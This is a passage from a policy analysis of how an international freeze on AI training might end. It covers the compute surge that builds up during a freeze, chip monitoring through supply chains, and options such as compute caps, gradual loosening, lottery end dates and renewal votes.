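In this example, the leader needs only 3.6 months after the restart to make progress that would have taken it 18 months before the pause, because its companies bought chips during the pause.

If nobody caps compute and it doubles every six months, it will grow 16-fold during a two-year freeze and 1,024-fold during a five-year freeze. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so research speeds up less. The last column of the table applies Gan's equations to the 18-month stretch from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists.

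| Length of freeze | Compute at the end | Research capacity at the end | Time for the 18-month stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 18 months |
| 2 years | 16 times | 4 times | 6.5 months |
| 3 years | 64 times | 8 times | 3.6 months |
| 5 years | 1,024 times | 32 times | about 1 month |

A rush could start without any government cheating or intending one. Companies could buy chips during the freeze to serve their customers, then switch them to training on the end date. The halt in battleship building ended in a similar burst of construction, but battleships took years to build, while a company can reassign a data centre much faster.

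One conclusion is that a freeze on training only lets progress build up and then releases it in a more dangerous form. Researchers would have years to study models at the frozen level, but new ones would then arrive several times faster than before. Some developers would deliberately add to the surge by preparing for it. Finke suggests that negotiators might have to restrict these preparations too, which would make the agreement harder to enforce.

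One reply is that the time would still have been well spent. In Gan's model, which includes the surge, a 24-month joint pause with continued safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80 percent to 7 percent. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the modelled danger at every later level to about 36 percent of what it would have been. But the 7 percent figure also assumes that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's programme. If both continue to the end, the same pause lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 99 percent to 79 percent. Most of the apparent benefit therefore depends on that assumption, which has little to do with the surge.

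The projection may also overstate how much compute would build up. Gan treats compute growth as fixed, but acknowledges that slower development could change how much companies invest. A company that could not train bigger models for five years would have less reason to buy a thousand times as much compute, though it might still buy a lot to run existing models for customers. A known end date would weaken this effect, because investors could time new data centres to open when training resumed.

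The other reply is that governments can limit chips as well as training. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, defending its proposed agreement, notes that few companies make the necessary parts. One Taiwanese firm, TSMC, manufactures almost all the leading AI processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that etch their smallest features, and three companies dominate the market for the fast memory the processors need. A coalition of the United States, China and their close allies could therefore monitor nearly all new production. Old chips also wear out and become obsolete, so in time inspectors would have tracked most of the useful chips from the factory.

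The team makes this argument mainly about countries outside the agreement, which could not stockpile chips if the members refused to supply them. The surge is mostly a problem among members. If they put their chips in monitored data centres but keep adding more, inspectors will know exactly how much compute will be available when the freeze ends but will have no power to reduce it. A ceiling on total compute would prevent this buildup, but the chip and data-centre industries would presumably oppose it because it would cost them far more than a limit on training runs.

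### Changing how the freeze ends

A cap on compute deals with the surge most directly. In Gan's model, it would also stop the response window from shrinking, because the follower would need as long to catch up in the second year as in the first. The cap would have to limit total computing power rather than the number of chips, since a company could otherwise add computing power by replacing old chips one for one with better ones.

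Whom a freeze favours depends on where governments set the cap on compute. If each country stays at its present level, the United States keeps its lead in hardware as well as in models. China's position would not improve, and Lee's question about cooperation would be harder to answer. A common ceiling near the American level would be much more attractive to Beijing, because China could build up while the United States stood still. Japan asked for roughly the same from the larger navies in 1934. But as the two countries' compute became equal, the time China needed to catch up would fall below the critical window, so Washington would find this fairer cap harder to police.

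Governments could instead raise the limit on training gradually, as Finke suggests. Suppose a two-year freeze has left companies with 16 times their original compute. If the limit on a training run then doubled every three months while compute kept doubling every six, the limit would take another two years to catch up. Researchers could study each new generation of models before the next one arrived, and a company that had prepared for the first increase could only double the size of its training runs when it came.

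Gradual loosening would help a follower that had enough chips to reach each new limit. Both countries would be training models of the same maximum size, so the leader's additional chips would give it less of an advantage, though it could still use them to run more experiments and find better algorithms. If the follower had too few chips to reach the limit, the leader could pull further ahead at every step.

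A limit that continues by default weakens the reason to prepare. In the earlier example of two rivals, preparation was worthwhile because the chance of a lapse was 0.3. If continuing by default cut that chance to 0.1, preparation would be worth only 0.1 points, less than the 0.25 points it would use up, and neither rival would prepare. This rule favours whichever side is happier with the freeze. That would often be the leader, but it could be a follower that expected to lose an open race. If China wanted to catch up, continuing by default would remove the main attraction of an end date, because China would have to offer something to be released and Washington could refuse.

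A public lottery could make the end date uncertain by giving the freeze a 1-in-24 chance of ending each month, so that it lasted two years on average. Nobody would know the last month in advance, so nobody could plan to open a data centre the day the freeze ended. But companies that wanted to be ready would have to keep teams and plans waiting throughout, which would cost more than preparing for a fixed date. Kennedy raised the same objection to another nuclear test moratorium. A lottery might therefore favour a government that could order its companies to stay prepared, and it would do nothing about chips accumulated for other purposes.

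The lottery would also remove the protection that a nearby end date gives the leader. One month before a fixed end date, a follower that still needed 5.7 months to catch up would have no chance of overtaking in time. Under the lottery, the freeze would have only about a 22 percent chance of ending before that follower caught up. A lottery would therefore discourage preparation but leave more time for a breakout. If the end depended instead on a finding by safety researchers, it would also be uncertain, but the advantage would go to whoever could influence the finding or learn of it first, as it did to the Soviet government in 1961.

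Votes on renewal would give the two governments regular chances to adjust the terms, which they would need because a standard that works at first can become too weak. In Gan's example, inspectors who take 10 months to discover a secret programme are quick enough when the follower needs 12 months to catch up, but too slow a year later, when it needs 8.6 months. A government could refuse to renew unless the inspections improved. Gan also suggests, without testing it in the model, that repeated renewals might support cooperation by giving each side more to lose.

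If renewal needed both countries' consent, it would favour the one that was readier to race. At present that would probably be the United States, which would restart with better models and more chips and so could demand concessions at each renewal. China's bargaining power would grow as it closed the hardware gap, and it could ask for access to chips in return for another year. Finke adds that a renewal date gives companies an obvious moment to lobby their governments. An annual vote would also give companies a reason to stay prepared, unless they were confident of the result.
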